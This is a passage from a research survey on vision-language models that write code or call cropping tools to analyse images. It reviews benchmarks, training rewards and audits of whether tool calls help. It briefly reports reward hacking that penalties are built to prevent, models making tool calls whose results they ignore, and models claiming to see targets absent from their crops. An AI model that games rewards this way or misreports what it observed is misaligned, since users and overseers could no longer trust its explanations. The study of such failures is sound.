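| V* | 74.6 | 83.7 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 82.2 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 69.4 | 75.6 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.0 |
| HR-Bench 8K | 67.5 | 72.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 | 72.0 |
| MVToolBench | 18.1 | 60.1 | 28.6 | 65.4 | 24.2 |

The larger model gained only 1.3 to 2.2 points on the three cropping tests, which supports the objection, and 36.8 points on MVToolBench. But these are gains over the same model before training, so they don't isolate the effect of the tool. MVToolBench also resembles CodeVision's training. It uses photographs from the HierText collection, which supplied some of the training examples, and requires the same rotations, flips and small crops.

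The result supports giving a model tools more strongly than it supports letting the model write its own code, because three rotations, two flips and a crop would fit easily into a fixed set of tools. Guo and colleagues answer that code lets a model go beyond any such set, and they show CodeVision combining five operations in one run, three of which never appeared in its reinforcement learning data. Those examples show that a model can do this, but not how often it improves the answer.

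### How developers train models to use code on images

Thyme, DeepEyesV2 and CodeVision, unlike PyVision, depend on training. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) audits whether tool calls affect the answers of six such models. It notes that Thyme writes Python to crop and zoom, while the other five use a fixed tool for the same operations. DeepEyesV2's training data includes 65,000 worked examples of a model using tools over several steps, according to *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026).

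In the first of CodeVision's two training stages, Guo and colleagues used GPT-5 to produce about 5,000 worked examples. They rotated or flipped an image, had GPT-5 write code to correct it, and checked the result against the original. Some examples contained deliberate mistakes, such as the wrong tool or a missing library, so that the model would learn to read an error message and try again. This stage taught CodeVision how to write tool calls, but afterward the smaller model scored 71.7% on V*, slightly lower than before.

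Reinforcement learning on about 40,000 problems came next. Instead of an outcome-only reward, Guo and colleagues gave each attempt $\tau$ a score with three parts:

$$R(\tau) = A(\tau) + \beta_1 \left[ S(a_1) + S(a_2) + \dots + S(a_T) \right] - \beta_2 P(\tau)$$

$R(\tau)$ is the total score, and $A(\tau)$ rewards a correct final answer in the right format. $S(a_t)$, the strategy reward, is given for useful tool calls, and $P(\tau)$ penalizes unwanted behavior. Here $a_t$ is the model's action at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. The researchers set the weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ to 1.0 and 0.5.

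For a rotation or a flip, the strategy reward is a single bonus for the correct operation. For a crop, it depends on how well the model's rectangle overlaps the correct one, measured as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. A second crop earns a reward only if it improves on the best one so far.

The model can also earn a bonus for an operation that nobody listed as necessary, such as raising the contrast of a dim photograph. It attempts the problem eight times, and the software compares the attempts that used extra operations with those that didn't. If the attempts with extra operations did better and those without succeeded at most once, the successful attempts with extra operations receive the bonus.

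The penalties stop the model from earning these rewards without solving the problem. They apply to unnecessary steps, to turning an image that needed no correction, and to correct answers where the crop barely overlapped the relevant area. In one run without the penalties, the model rotated an image correctly, but then kept rotating and flipping it and answered wrongly.

Guo and colleagues removed parts of the score to see which mattered. Without the penalties, CodeVision-7B reached 71.2% on V*, compared with 83.7% for the full version. Without the strategy reward, it reached 78.5% on V* and 50.7% on MVToolBench. They conclude that rewarding only the outcome isn't enough. The strategy reward helps, but the model trained without it still kept most of the 42-point gain on MVToolBench.

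### The cost of looking again

Each extra look at an image takes time because the model has to write a program, wait for it to run and process the new image. Each result also adds to the model's context. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) shows how much this effort varies among current models. The test has 161 questions about scientific images, and every model has code execution and image tools. Artificial Analysis ran each question three times and counted it as solved only if all three answers were correct. It didn't test the models without tools, so the results can't show how much the tools helped.

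Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, at 64%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 63%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 60% and 59%, but Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls. The cost per question ranged from $0.02 for GPT-6 Luna to $1.77 for Grok 4.7. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.06, about a thirtieth as much as Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 61%. The cost differences partly reflect each company's prices, so they don't measure the cost of the tools alone.

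One question shows how differently the models worked. They had to find the weight range of a faint spot labelled 22 in an image of a gel, which separates proteins by weight. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image to four times its width and height, looked at it and gave the correct range, 40-50 kilodaltons (a unit of molecular weight), in six turns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns to measure the reference bands, find the spot's position between them and calculate a weight of about 48.7 kilodaltons.

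Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and looked at 20 images, then answered 50-70 kilodaltons. Artificial Analysis suggests that it judged the weight from the printed label instead of the spot. By Claude's measurements, the label was only 13 pixels higher than the spot, at a height that corresponds to about 53 kilodaltons. Grok's grids and guide lines didn't correct the error because they helped it measure the position of the label.

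Repeating a question also shows which answers depend on luck. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three-quarters of the questions at least once, but Kimi solved only 45% all three times, compared with Astra's 63%. Artificial Analysis also found that more intelligent models tended to call fewer tools. Some developers limit the number of steps to control the cost. *S1-VL* (2026) describes a model for scientific images whose loop ends after eight turns. Under that limit, Astra would still have had enough turns to solve the gel question, but Claude would have run out before it reached the calculation.

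## What if the answer must be computed from the pixels?

Crop-and-zoom helps when a person could read the answer in the enlarged crop. Other questions have exact answers that must be calculated from the pixels, such as how many pixels out of line a pasted region is with the rest of a photograph, or whether and how someone remixed the colour channels. An interpreter should make more difference on these questions than on reading small street signs.

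### How a program finds a shift

When someone shifts a picture sideways and the pixels wrap around to the other edge, a program can calculate how far they moved. Take a single row of six pixels with these brightness values:

20, 24, 28, 32, 36, 40

A shift of two pixels to the right turns it into:

36, 40, 20, 24, 28, 32

A program that receives only the second row can still find the shift. It subtracts each value from the next and ignores the sign, which gives 4, 20, 4, 4, 4. The 20 marks the seam, where the old right edge now touches the old left edge. The seam comes right after the second column, so the shift is two.

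One row of a photograph isn't enough, because the side of a building can also cause a sudden jump in brightness. The program therefore adds up the differences over all rows:

$$D(j) = \sum_{i} \left| I(i, j+1) - I(i, j) \right|$$

Here $I(i, j)$ is the brightness of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and $D(j)$ is the total difference between column $j$ and the next one. The program picks the column with the largest total. The side of a building usually crosses only some of the rows, while the seam runs from top to bottom. Swapping rows and columns gives the vertical shift.

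In a 512 by 512 pixel image, this takes about 260,000 subtractions for each direction. Python does them in a fraction of a second. A model working in text would have to write them all out, and it doesn't have the exact pixel values.

### Thirty tasks of this kind

Yang and colleagues built CwI-Bench, published in August 2026, from 30 families of such tasks. Twelve families involve transformations, including the shift above, rotations and photographs cut into shuffled tiles. Six involve patterns and shapes, such as the spacing of faint stripes laid over a photograph. Seven ask for a location, such as that of a rectangle smoothed with a blur filter, and five ask about colours.

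For each question, a program chooses the answer first and then makes an image to match, so nobody has to label anything. It might pick a shift of 171 pixels across and 201 down, then move a photograph by that amount. The program also discards any image for which a guess by eye would be close enough to count as correct.

There is no partial credit. Both parts of a shift must be within two pixels, and in the hardest jigsaws a model must place all 36 tiles correctly. Each model answered the same 3,000 test questions, 100 from each family. The table gives the average scores in percent. In thinking mode, a model reasons at length before it answers.

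| Model | Tool-free, thinking off | Tool-free, thinking on | With an interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 12.9 | 25.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.6 | 14.4 | 32.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.3 | 12.5 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.2 | 10.6 | 11.1 |
| gemma-4-26B-A4B | 10.8 | 11.5 | 27.7 |
| gemma-4-12B | 9.4 | 10.6 | 15.1 |

Qwen3.5-27B, an open model of moderate size, scored higher with an interpreter than GPT-5.6-luna did in thinking mode without one. Thyme and two other systems trained to crop and edit images scored about 2%. These three models are small, and they were trained for a different kind of question.

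GPT-5.6-luna used the interpreter with its thinking mode off, so the first and last columns are the cleaner comparison for that model. They differ by 30 points, more than most of the gains on cropping tests. But on nine of the 30 tasks, GPT-5.6-luna did better by thinking in text than by writing code without thinking. For instance, it found the odd cells in a grid of similar objects 72% of the time by thinking and 63% with code. Yang and colleagues didn't test the model with both together, which might well improve its score.

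Not every task needs code as much as they claim. With no tools and no thinking, GPT-5.6-luna found the shift in 73% of the single shifted photographs, and code raised this only to 81%. It may have located the seam by sight, but that can't be the whole explanation, because it got every question wrong when it had to compare a photograph with a shifted copy, which should also have a visible seam. Qwen3.5-27B's results fit the claim better, with 0% on single shifted photographs without tools and 44% with code.

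### Why the smallest model gained so little

All six models had an interpreter that could run any program they wrote, but Qwen3.5-9B gained only half a point over its thinking mode, which could easily be chance, while Qwen3.5-27B gained 18 points. On the photograph and its shifted copy, both Qwen models scored zero without tools. With code, the 27B model reached 72% and the 9B model 12%.

An interpreter runs whatever program the model writes, so the gain depends on the model's programming skill, including its choice of method. Yang and colleagues argue that once a computer does the calculating, the hard part is deciding which algorithm to write. Their results support this, since Qwen3.5-9B rose to 34.5% when they gave it written procedures that the larger model had developed by repairing its failed programs. The smaller model could evidently write much of the code once it had the method.

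Models that are better at programming also did poorly on some tasks. Even with an interpreter, GPT-5.6-luna solved none of the jigsaws and measured only 1% of the winding, self-crossing paths correctly.

The size of these gains is a poor guide to how much an interpreter helps with everyday questions, because Yang and colleagues chose tasks that need computation and removed images that a person could judge by eye. The results show what an interpreter can add when the answer depends on computation, but not how often people ask such questions. People who upload holiday photographs, for example, probably rarely ask them.

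### Drawing the answer with code

A program can also draw its answer. *Solve Vision with Code* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) compares coding agents with video models on 500 visual tasks. A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and revise its own programs. A video model generates video frames directly.

Each task consists of a picture and an instruction, such as drawing a red ring around the second-largest circle or moving a figure through a grid by a shortest route. The answer is a short video showing the instruction being carried out. Scoring software compares the video with the known solution and marks it between 0 and 1. The agents had to write a program that drew the video, and could not call any model that generates images or video. They had one attempt and up to 30 minutes per task.

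Codex with GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.923, Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.1 0.894, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.893. The best video model scored 0.670, although its developers had trained it on half of the benchmark's task families and used the scoring software as the reward. Veo 3.1, Google's video model, scored 0.309. Code alone didn't guarantee a good result. The best open model, GLM-5, scored 0.572, and several weaker open models rarely or never produced a video.

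The gap of about 0.25 doesn't measure the value of an interpreter, because Luo and colleagues compared video with code using systems that also differ in their underlying models and training. They didn't test one model with and without code, and GPT-6 Astra might have named the second-largest circle correctly in plain words. Luo and colleagues also took the video models' scores from a published leaderboard rather than rerunning them. Each video model produced a single sample, while an agent could measure the picture, check its work and start again.

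The pictures also favoured the agents because software had drawn them with flat colours and exact shapes, so a program could separate the objects by colour and measure them. The agents' lead was largest on perception tasks, where all three scored above 0.93 and the best video model scored 0.488. Luo and colleagues caution that this exaggerates the advantage, because code does that kind of measuring exactly. The gap was smallest on tasks where objects change over time, which a video model may learn more naturally from videos. Photographs with shadows, textures and partly hidden objects would be a harder test for code, but the study doesn't include them.

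### Programs that read the image and programs that only draw

The agents reached their answers in two ways. One task showed three circles of increasing size and four candidates for the next. Claude Code's program measured the widths as 21, 39 and 57 pixels, found a constant difference of 18, predicted a width of 75 and tested each candidate against it. Codex picked the right candidate before writing its program, which only drew a highlight at fixed coordinates. The two agents' videos received the same score.

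Luo and colleagues call the first kind of program depictive and the second propositional, after two theories of mental imagery. To tell them apart, they reran each program on another picture from the same task family. A depictive program measures the new picture, while a propositional one redraws its old answer. Codex's program for marking the second-largest of three circles still marked the right one when they reran it on a picture with four.

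They classified 1,385 programs from the three leading agents. On perception tasks, 67% of the programs read the image, compared with 45% on transformations, 33% on tasks about abstract rules and 27% on tasks that needed outside knowledge. The share that only drew a finished answer was 26% on abstract rules and 28% on outside knowledge, but just 6% on transformations. Other programs fell in between. In some of these, for example, only part of the answer adapted to the new picture.

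A program that reads the image may not work on others. The researchers counted a program as depictive even if it crashed while measuring the new picture, as three of the 15 programs for the second-largest circle did.

A model whose final program contains a fixed answer may have computed that answer in earlier scripts rather than found it by looking at the image. Gemini CLI opened the image file on only ten of the 500 tasks and otherwise examined the pixels through short scripts. Yet 17% of its final programs only drew a finished answer, using values that earlier scripts had measured. The classification covers only the last program in a session, so it misses any earlier calculation.

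The share of programs that read the image didn't predict the scores. Codex came first with only 35%, compared with 61% for Claude Code. For a single task, a fixed answer works as well as a measured one if it is right, but someone with a thousand similar pictures would need a program that measures each one.

### Rebuilding a chart as code

A chart usually begins as a table of numbers and some plotting code. In *RECODE*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2025) had a model work backwards from the picture to code that would draw it, a process called derendering. The model can then calculate with the numbers in the code instead of judging the heights of bars.

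RECODE works in four steps, all with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

1. The model extracts the text in the chart and writes five programs that might reproduce it.
2. Python runs all five, and a pixel comparison picks the drawing closest to the original.
3. The model looks at the original and the best drawing, lists the differences and writes five revised programs. RECODE normally does this twice.
4. The model answers the question from the final code and the original image.

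The comparison in step 2 uses the mean squared error:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} (I_n - R_n)^2$$

Here $I_n$ and $R_n$ are the values of pixel $n$ in the original and the redrawn chart, and $N$ is the number of values. A perfect copy scores zero. Choosing by this measure worked as well as the best of the alternatives, which included having Gemini judge the drawings, and it takes almost no compute.

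On CharXiv's reasoning questions about scientific charts, accuracy rose from 58% to 73% before any revision and to 77% after two rounds of revision. People scored 80%. The gains were smaller where Gemini already did well. Scores rose from 89.4% to 93.2% on ChartQA, which has charts on everyday topics, and from 90.8% to 94.2% on Geometry3K, a set of school geometry problems with diagrams.

Shen and colleagues also tested how much perfect code would help. They had Gemini write code for 200 charts, redrew the charts from that code and corrected the reference answers to match. Gemini then answered 75% of the questions correctly from the image alone, 93% from the code alone and 94% from both. The code contained the exact numbers because the charts were drawn from it. With a real chart, the model has to estimate those numbers from the image.

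A calculation from rebuilt code is therefore exact only for the reconstruction. If the model reads a value of 75 as 72, the program will calculate with 72. Shen and colleagues expect the model to notice the mistake when it compares the original chart with the reconstruction, and sometimes it probably does. But a bar that is slightly too short changes few pixels, and a misplaced title could affect the error more.

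With five programs in each of three rounds, RECODE also needs at least sixteen calls to the model, whereas a direct answer needs one. Some of the improvement may come from the repeated attempts.

### Drawing a figure the problem doesn't have

Many mathematics problems describe a figure only in words. Chen, Meng and Zhou (2025), in *Figure It Out*, trained a model, FIGR, to draw such figures with code while it reasons. The interpreter returns the drawing, and the model can look at it, change the code and draw again, for up to three rounds.

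In one FIGR example, two squares of equal area $T$ overlap so that the centre of each is a corner of the other. The task is to find the ratio of the total area they cover to the area they share. FIGR set $T$ to 1, wrote a program that drew the squares, and got 1.75 divided by 0.25, or 7. It tried again with $T = 4$ and got the same ratio. This is correct for any $T$, because the overlap is a quarter of one square, so the two squares together cover $2T - T/4 = 7T/4$, seven times the overlap.

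Chen and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, an open vision-language model, and trained it by reinforcement learning on 103,000 mathematics problems. Each attempt earned a reward with three parts:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{fmt}} + R_{\text{vis}}$$

The first part rewards a correct answer, and the second rewards the right format. The third, $R_{\text{vis}}$, encourages drawing where it is likely to help. Another language model labelled each problem in advance as suited to a diagram or not. A correct answer with code that ran earned an extra 1.0 on a suitable problem and 0.2 on any other. Answers that were wrong or lacked working code earned no bonus.

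The table gives accuracy in percent. The average covers seven sets of mathematics problems. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics competition. The middle column shows results for the same model after reinforcement learning in text alone.

| Test | Before training | Trained in text | FIGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven sets | 67.34 | 69.23 | 74.11 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.20 | 69.22 | 79.32 |
| BeyondAIME | 43.00 | 46.00 | 54.00 |
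| MATH 500 | 93.60 | 94.40 | 95.00 |

The text-trained version shows that practice on the same problems accounts for only about two of the seven points gained on average. But that version had no interpreter, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of seeing a figure from that of calculating in Python. In the problem with the squares, FIGR's program used a geometry library, which can calculate an overlap even if the model never looks at the drawing. The reward doesn't separate the two benefits either, because it depends on whether the code ran and the answer was right, not on whether the figure helped.

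### Writing the program once and reusing it

The systems described so far write new code for every question, which risks a new error each time. In *VisualCoding*, Liu, Jin and Li (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a single reusable program for a whole family of tasks, such as mazes. Gemini tested each version on labelled training examples, examined the failures and revised the program. The finished program then answers new questions, and no model rewrites or interprets its output.

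Searching for a route with code avoids a kind of error that written advice can't prevent. In one maze, an agent was told not to cross blue wall cells, but it described a route through a wall and gave the wrong answer. A search program that treats walls as blocked can't return such a route if it has identified the walls correctly.

Since a program may fail on unusual pictures, Liu and colleagues added a rule that decides when to trust it. The rule looks at measurements the program makes along the way, such as the strength of a repeating pattern. They chose it by solving

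$$\max_{g} \sum_i s_i(g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\sum_i s_i(g)\, c_i}{\sum_i s_i(g)} \geq \tau$$

For training example $i$, $s_i(g)$ is 1 if rule $g$ accepts the program's answer and 0 if it doesn't, and $c_i$ is 1 if that answer is correct. The chosen rule accepts as many answers as possible while keeping the share of accepted answers that are correct at $\tau$ or higher. It must also accept a minimum number of examples, so that the choice doesn't rest on one or two lucky cases. When the rule rejects an answer, an ordinary agent with tools takes over.

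The tests covered 69 task families and 2,960 questions from four benchmarks, including TIR-Bench. The table compares average percentages across the four benchmarks for the ordinary agent and VisualCoding.

| Model | Ordinary agent with tools | With VisualCoding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.8 | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 60.7 | 71.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 43.4 | 68.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.7 | 63.7 |

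The two weakest models gained the most because the stored programs replaced their answers on many questions. The programs work equally well whichever model calls them, so a cheap model can benefit from code that a stronger one wrote. On TIR-Bench's mazes, VisualCoding solved every question, while the ordinary Gemini agent solved 95% at least once in four attempts.

Both columns include tools, so the gain comes from preparing and reusing programs, not from access to an interpreter. The ordinary agent also had no labelled examples to learn from. XSkill, the best rival method that used them, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro to 71.7%, about four and a half points below VisualCoding. VisualCoding also requires knowing which family a question belongs to, so it suits a company that checks the same kind of form or diagram every day better than someone who uploads a new kind of puzzle.

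## Does the code cause the gains?

A model can score higher with a tool even if the tool didn't help. Some of the gains described so far may come from extra training or a more detailed prompt. A model can also call a tool, ignore the result and answer from the original image.

*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to identify the material of a glove in a photograph of street food. Before answering, the agent wrote and ran a Python program that only loaded the photograph and displayed it again, without cropping or enlarging it. A model without tools answered correctly at the first attempt.

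Researchers can compare a trained model's scores with and without a tool, and they can also tamper with what the tool returns. Most who have tampered with a tool's output studied crop-and-zoom.

### Counting what a tool fixes and breaks

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, start with the gap between a model's tool-available and tool-free accuracy and split it into four terms. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right without the tool. It then answers them again with the tool available:

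| Result without the tool | Model calls the tool | Model doesn't call it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (20 questions) | 12 questions, of which 6 become right | 8 questions, of which 1 becomes right |
| Right (80 questions) | 30 questions, of which 3 become wrong | 50 questions, of which 1 becomes wrong |

The model gains seven correct answers and loses four, so its score rises from 80 to 83. Ma and colleagues label the six gains that followed a tool call "call gain" and the three losses that followed one "call harm". The remaining gain and loss happened without a call. They are labeled "schema gain" and "schema harm" because the schema, the tool's description in the prompt, can affect an answer even if the model never uses the tool.

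As a formula, the gap $G$ is

$$
\begin{aligned}
G = {} & P(F)\,P(c \mid F)\,P(\text{right} \mid c, F) + P(F)\,P(\neg c \mid F)\,P(\text{right} \mid \neg c, F) \\
& - P(S)\,P(c \mid S)\,P(\text{wrong} \mid c, S) - P(S)\,P(\neg c \mid S)\,P(\text{wrong} \mid \neg c, S)
\end{aligned}
$$

$F$ is the set of questions the model fails without the tool, $S$ is the set it solves without the tool, $c$ means that it calls the tool, and $\neg c$ means that it doesn't. With the numbers from the table, this gives

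$$
\begin{aligned}
G = {} & 0.20 \times 0.60 \times 0.50 + 0.20 \times 0.40 \times 0.125 \\
& - 0.80 \times 0.375 \times 0.10 - 0.80 \times 0.625 \times 0.02 \\
= {} & 0.06 + 0.01 - 0.03 - 0.01 = 0.03
\end{aligned}
$$

Each term multiplies the size of a group of questions by how often the model calls (or doesn't call) the tool on them and how often the answer then changes. Separating the terms matters because a net gain of three points could also come from thirty corrections and twenty-seven losses, and a developer would treat that model very differently. The split is also consistent with the smaller gains of stronger models, which have fewer failures for a tool to fix.

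### What the training changed

Ma and colleagues applied this method to two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Only the second came from its developer already trained to crop and zoom. They trained both with outcome-only reinforcement learning on about 15,000 questions and tested them at regular intervals on six benchmarks: V\*, the two versions of HR-Bench, and the easy, medium and hard parts of VisualProbe, another visual search test.

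Most of the improvement also appeared when they took the tool away. To measure this, they compared two changes since the start of training, the change in tool-free accuracy, $f(t)$, and the change in the gap between tool-available and tool-free accuracy, $\Delta(t)$. The tool's share of the total is

$$S_{\text{tool}} = \frac{\int |\Delta(t)|\,dt}{\int |f(t)|\,dt + \int |\Delta(t)|\,dt}$$

The integrals add up the size of each change over the whole of training. The share was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL.

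A control experiment supports the idea that the models mainly got better at the questions themselves. Ma and colleagues repeated the training without the tool. Qwen2.5-VL then reached a tool-free accuracy of 64.4%, compared with 63.6% after training with the tool, and Qwen3-VL reached 67.8%, compared with 68.1%.

These shares measure only changes during training, though, so they leave out how much the tool already helped. Qwen3-VL averaged 53.0% without the tool and 61.2% with it, apparently before this training began, and the 0.22 excludes that eight-point lead. During training, the model's accuracy rose faster without the tool than with it available, so the 0.22 reflects a shrinking lead.

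The four terms show that the tool did less harm in both models as training went on. Qwen2.5-VL made fewer errors caused by the mere presence of the tool description, and Qwen3-VL made fewer errors caused by calling the tool. Call gain rose early and then levelled off in Qwen2.5-VL, but fell throughout training in Qwen3-VL. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models learned to coexist with the tool rather than master it.

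The gain from tool calls stays flat partly because the questions a model still fails late in training are the hardest ones. Ma and colleagues checked this by following the questions each model had failed at the start. Calls corrected a growing share of these questions as training went on, but the share did not grow among questions the model still couldn't answer without the tool.

They also read some of the remaining failures. On three of the benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL failed 370 questions without the tool both before and after training, and still failed them with the tool at the end. It didn't call the tool on 271 of them. Two of the researchers examined 100 of these and judged that the model should have called it in 82. In the 99 failures where the model did call the tool, the crop was wrong in 52. In another 37 the crop showed the evidence but the model still answered wrongly, and in the other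 ten the target remained too small or unclear. So cropping might have helped with many of these questions if the model had used it better.

When a tool call did correct an answer, it usually did so for the expected reason. Two doctoral students and Gemini 3 Pro reviewed 269 such corrections and agreed that Qwen3-VL had used the tool as a person would in 93% of its cases, and Qwen2.5-VL in 63%.

### Replacing the crops with random ones

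*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, published in August 2026, tests more directly whether the returned images matter. The researchers made three interventions on six open models. In the first, they removed the tool. In the second, they kept the tool but replaced every image it returned with a same-shaped crop from a random part of the picture. In the third, they replaced a single crop and measured how much the model's preference among the answers changed.

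They ran the first two on five sets of questions: V\*, both versions of HR-Bench, VisualProbe and MME-RealWorld-Lite, which has questions about everyday high-resolution scenes. The effect of having the tool ranged from a loss of 3.7 points for Qwen3-VL-8B on MME-RealWorld-Lite to a gain of 21.3 points for Mini-o3 on VisualProbe. The table shows percent accuracy on V\* and the average number of tool calls per question.

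| Model | Tool-free | With the tool | With random crops | Calls, normal crops | Calls, random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 2.1 | 9.1 |

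DeepEyes is the clearest case of a model that ignores what its tool returns. It called the tool about once per question, but it did no better with the tool than without it, and it did just as well with random crops.

Thyme's result looks similar but is weaker evidence. Its scores on 191 questions correspond to about 153 correct answers without the tool, 159 with it and 157 with random crops. Most of the small gain remained with random crops, which suggests that something other than the crops, perhaps the different prompt, produced it. But Thyme called the tool only about once every ten questions, so replacing the crops could have changed few answers even if every crop had been essential.

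The other three models' losses of 50 or 60 points don't measure how much crops normally add to their accuracy. These models often tried again when a crop didn't match their request. With random crops, Qwen3-VL-8B reached the limit of twelve calls on 59% of the questions, and a run that ended without an answer counted as wrong. When the researchers made it answer at the limit, it scored 73.0%, which is 18 points below its normal score and 11 points below its score with no tool. The random crops therefore probably misled or distracted the model as well as depriving it of evidence. Mini-o3 recovered much less, to 36.6%.

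Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% when given completely black images, higher than with random crops. A black image is easier to dismiss than a plausible but irrelevant crop. In one run, the model treated the black image as a technical fault, went back to the original photograph and identified the glove in it as rubber.

### Measuring the effect of one crop

For the third intervention, the researchers stopped three of the models just before and just after a call and read the probabilities they gave to each answer option. The gap $g$ is the probability of the correct option minus that of the most likely wrong one. It runs from −1, when the model is certain of a wrong answer, to 1, when it is certain of the right one. They compared the gap after the real crop with the gap after a random crop:

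$$\text{VEG} = (g_{\text{real}} - g_{\text{before}}) - (g_{\text{random}} - g_{\text{before}}) = g_{\text{real}} - g_{\text{random}}$$

Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) compares a real crop with a random one because the act of asking for a crop can make a model more confident. On V\*, DeepEyes's gap rose by an average of 0.41 after a real crop, but it also rose by 0.36 after a random one. For Qwen3-VL-8B the figures were 0.20 and almost zero, so its gain came from what the crop showed.

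Even Qwen3-VL-8B made many pointless calls. In 64% of its calls, the gap was already above 0.95, so a crop could add almost nothing. In the remaining calls, a real crop raised the gap by 0.55 more than a random one.

The researchers used these measurements to define two failure types. In "calling without looking", the returned image doesn't contribute to the answer, either because the model already strongly favoured the right option or because none of its crops helped. In "looking without planning", at least one crop helps, but the model keeps calling after it has enough evidence or until it runs out of calls. The table shows the percentage of runs on V\* in each group. The researchers label well-judged calls "calibrated".

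| Model | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Well-judged calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1 | 58.6 | 4.2 | 24.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2 | 70.7 | 3.1 | 20.9 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5 | 34.6 | 9.9 | 45.0 |

For Qwen3-VL-8B, runs with well-judged calls, a fifth of the total, raised accuracy by 7.6 points. The other groups together lowered it slightly, for a net gain of 6.9 points. For Mini-o3, runs with well-judged calls accounted for 3.3 points of the 5.5-point gain.

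This concentration is less surprising given that the sorting depends on the answer key. A run counts as well judged only if a crop moved the model towards the correct option. If a crop moves the model towards a wrong answer, its VEG is negative, and the run is classed as "calling without looking" even though the model did look. This seems to happen with Qwen3-VL-8B. When it answered wrongly, even the best crop in the run had an average VEG of −0.43. The 70.7% figure therefore probably overstates how often the model ignores its crops, though not how often its calls fail to help.

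The researchers suspect that outcome-only reinforcement learning causes both failure types, because it rewards useful and useless calls alike if the answer is correct. Testing this hypothesis would require training otherwise identical models with different rewards.

### Problems that only the tool solved

In June 2026, Guo, Yu and colleagues studied Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two agents that write Python, on charts, text in images and mathematics as well as detailed photographs. They ran each agent normally and then with a prompt that forbade code. They also trained a separate model on questions from the same source as DeepEyesV2's training data, but without examples of tool use.

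Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with its tools, 93.2% were also solved by the agent without tools or by the text-only model. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%.

A useful tool can also produce such overlaps. In the example with 100 questions, the model solves 83 with the tool, and it also solves 76 of those (92%) without the tool. The tool still adds three points. Counting a problem as solved without tools if either of two different models gets it right also raises the overlap.

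Tool calls did about as much harm as good in DeepEyesV2 and Thyme. On questions where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, 9.3% of its answers changed from wrong to right compared with its own tool-free run, and 9.4% changed from right to wrong. For Thyme, the figures were 4.5% and 4.0%.

The averages hide differences between tasks. DeepEyesV2 scored higher with its tools than without them on ChartQA (88.1% versus 83.3%) but lower on OCRBench (81.4% versus 86.6%). Thyme called its interpreter on 123 mathematics questions. Doing so corrected 27 answers and made only four correct ones wrong. This result is consistent with code helping more with calculation than with interpreting images, but the sample is small and DeepEyesV2 showed no such advantage on mathematics.

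Guo, Yu and colleagues also ran one test that kept the agent's program but blanked out its result, and another that kept the result but deleted the program. With the results blanked out, DeepEyesV2 scored 87.1% on ChartQA, only a point below its normal score, so most of its advantage there didn't depend on what the code returned. Writing the program may have helped it organise its reasoning, or the tool-free prompt may have hurt its performance. On text problems, by contrast, models lost almost all the benefit of writing programs if the programs weren't run.

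On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, blanking out the code's results lowered DeepEyesV2's score from 52.2% to 48.0%, close to the 48.6% it reached without tools. The results therefore seem to account for the gain on this benchmark. Guo, Yu and colleagues correctly emphasise that neither agent benefited consistently across benchmarks, but an average can hide the tasks where running the code probably mattered.

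### Does the crop show the target, and does the model notice?

A model can also reach the right answer after cropping the wrong part of the image. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o check the crops behind correct answers by DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner on the V\* benchmark. At least one crop showed an object the question asked about in 57% of DeepEyes's correct runs and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's.

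The other answers may not have been lucky guesses, because the models still had the whole photograph, and DeepEyes can answer most V\* questions from that alone. But a user who checks the crop to see why the model gave its answer would often be looking at the wrong part of the picture.

Even a crop of the right place helps only if the model reads it correctly. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (November 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's first crop with one that either contained the target or missed it. They then checked whether the model's next statement matched the image. The table gives their results on V\* in percent, including FaithTwI, a model they trained.

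| Model | Denied a target that was there | Claimed a target that wasn't there | Right about the crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6 | 98.8 | 50.0 |
| PixelReasoner | 2.3 | 56.9 | 70.8 |
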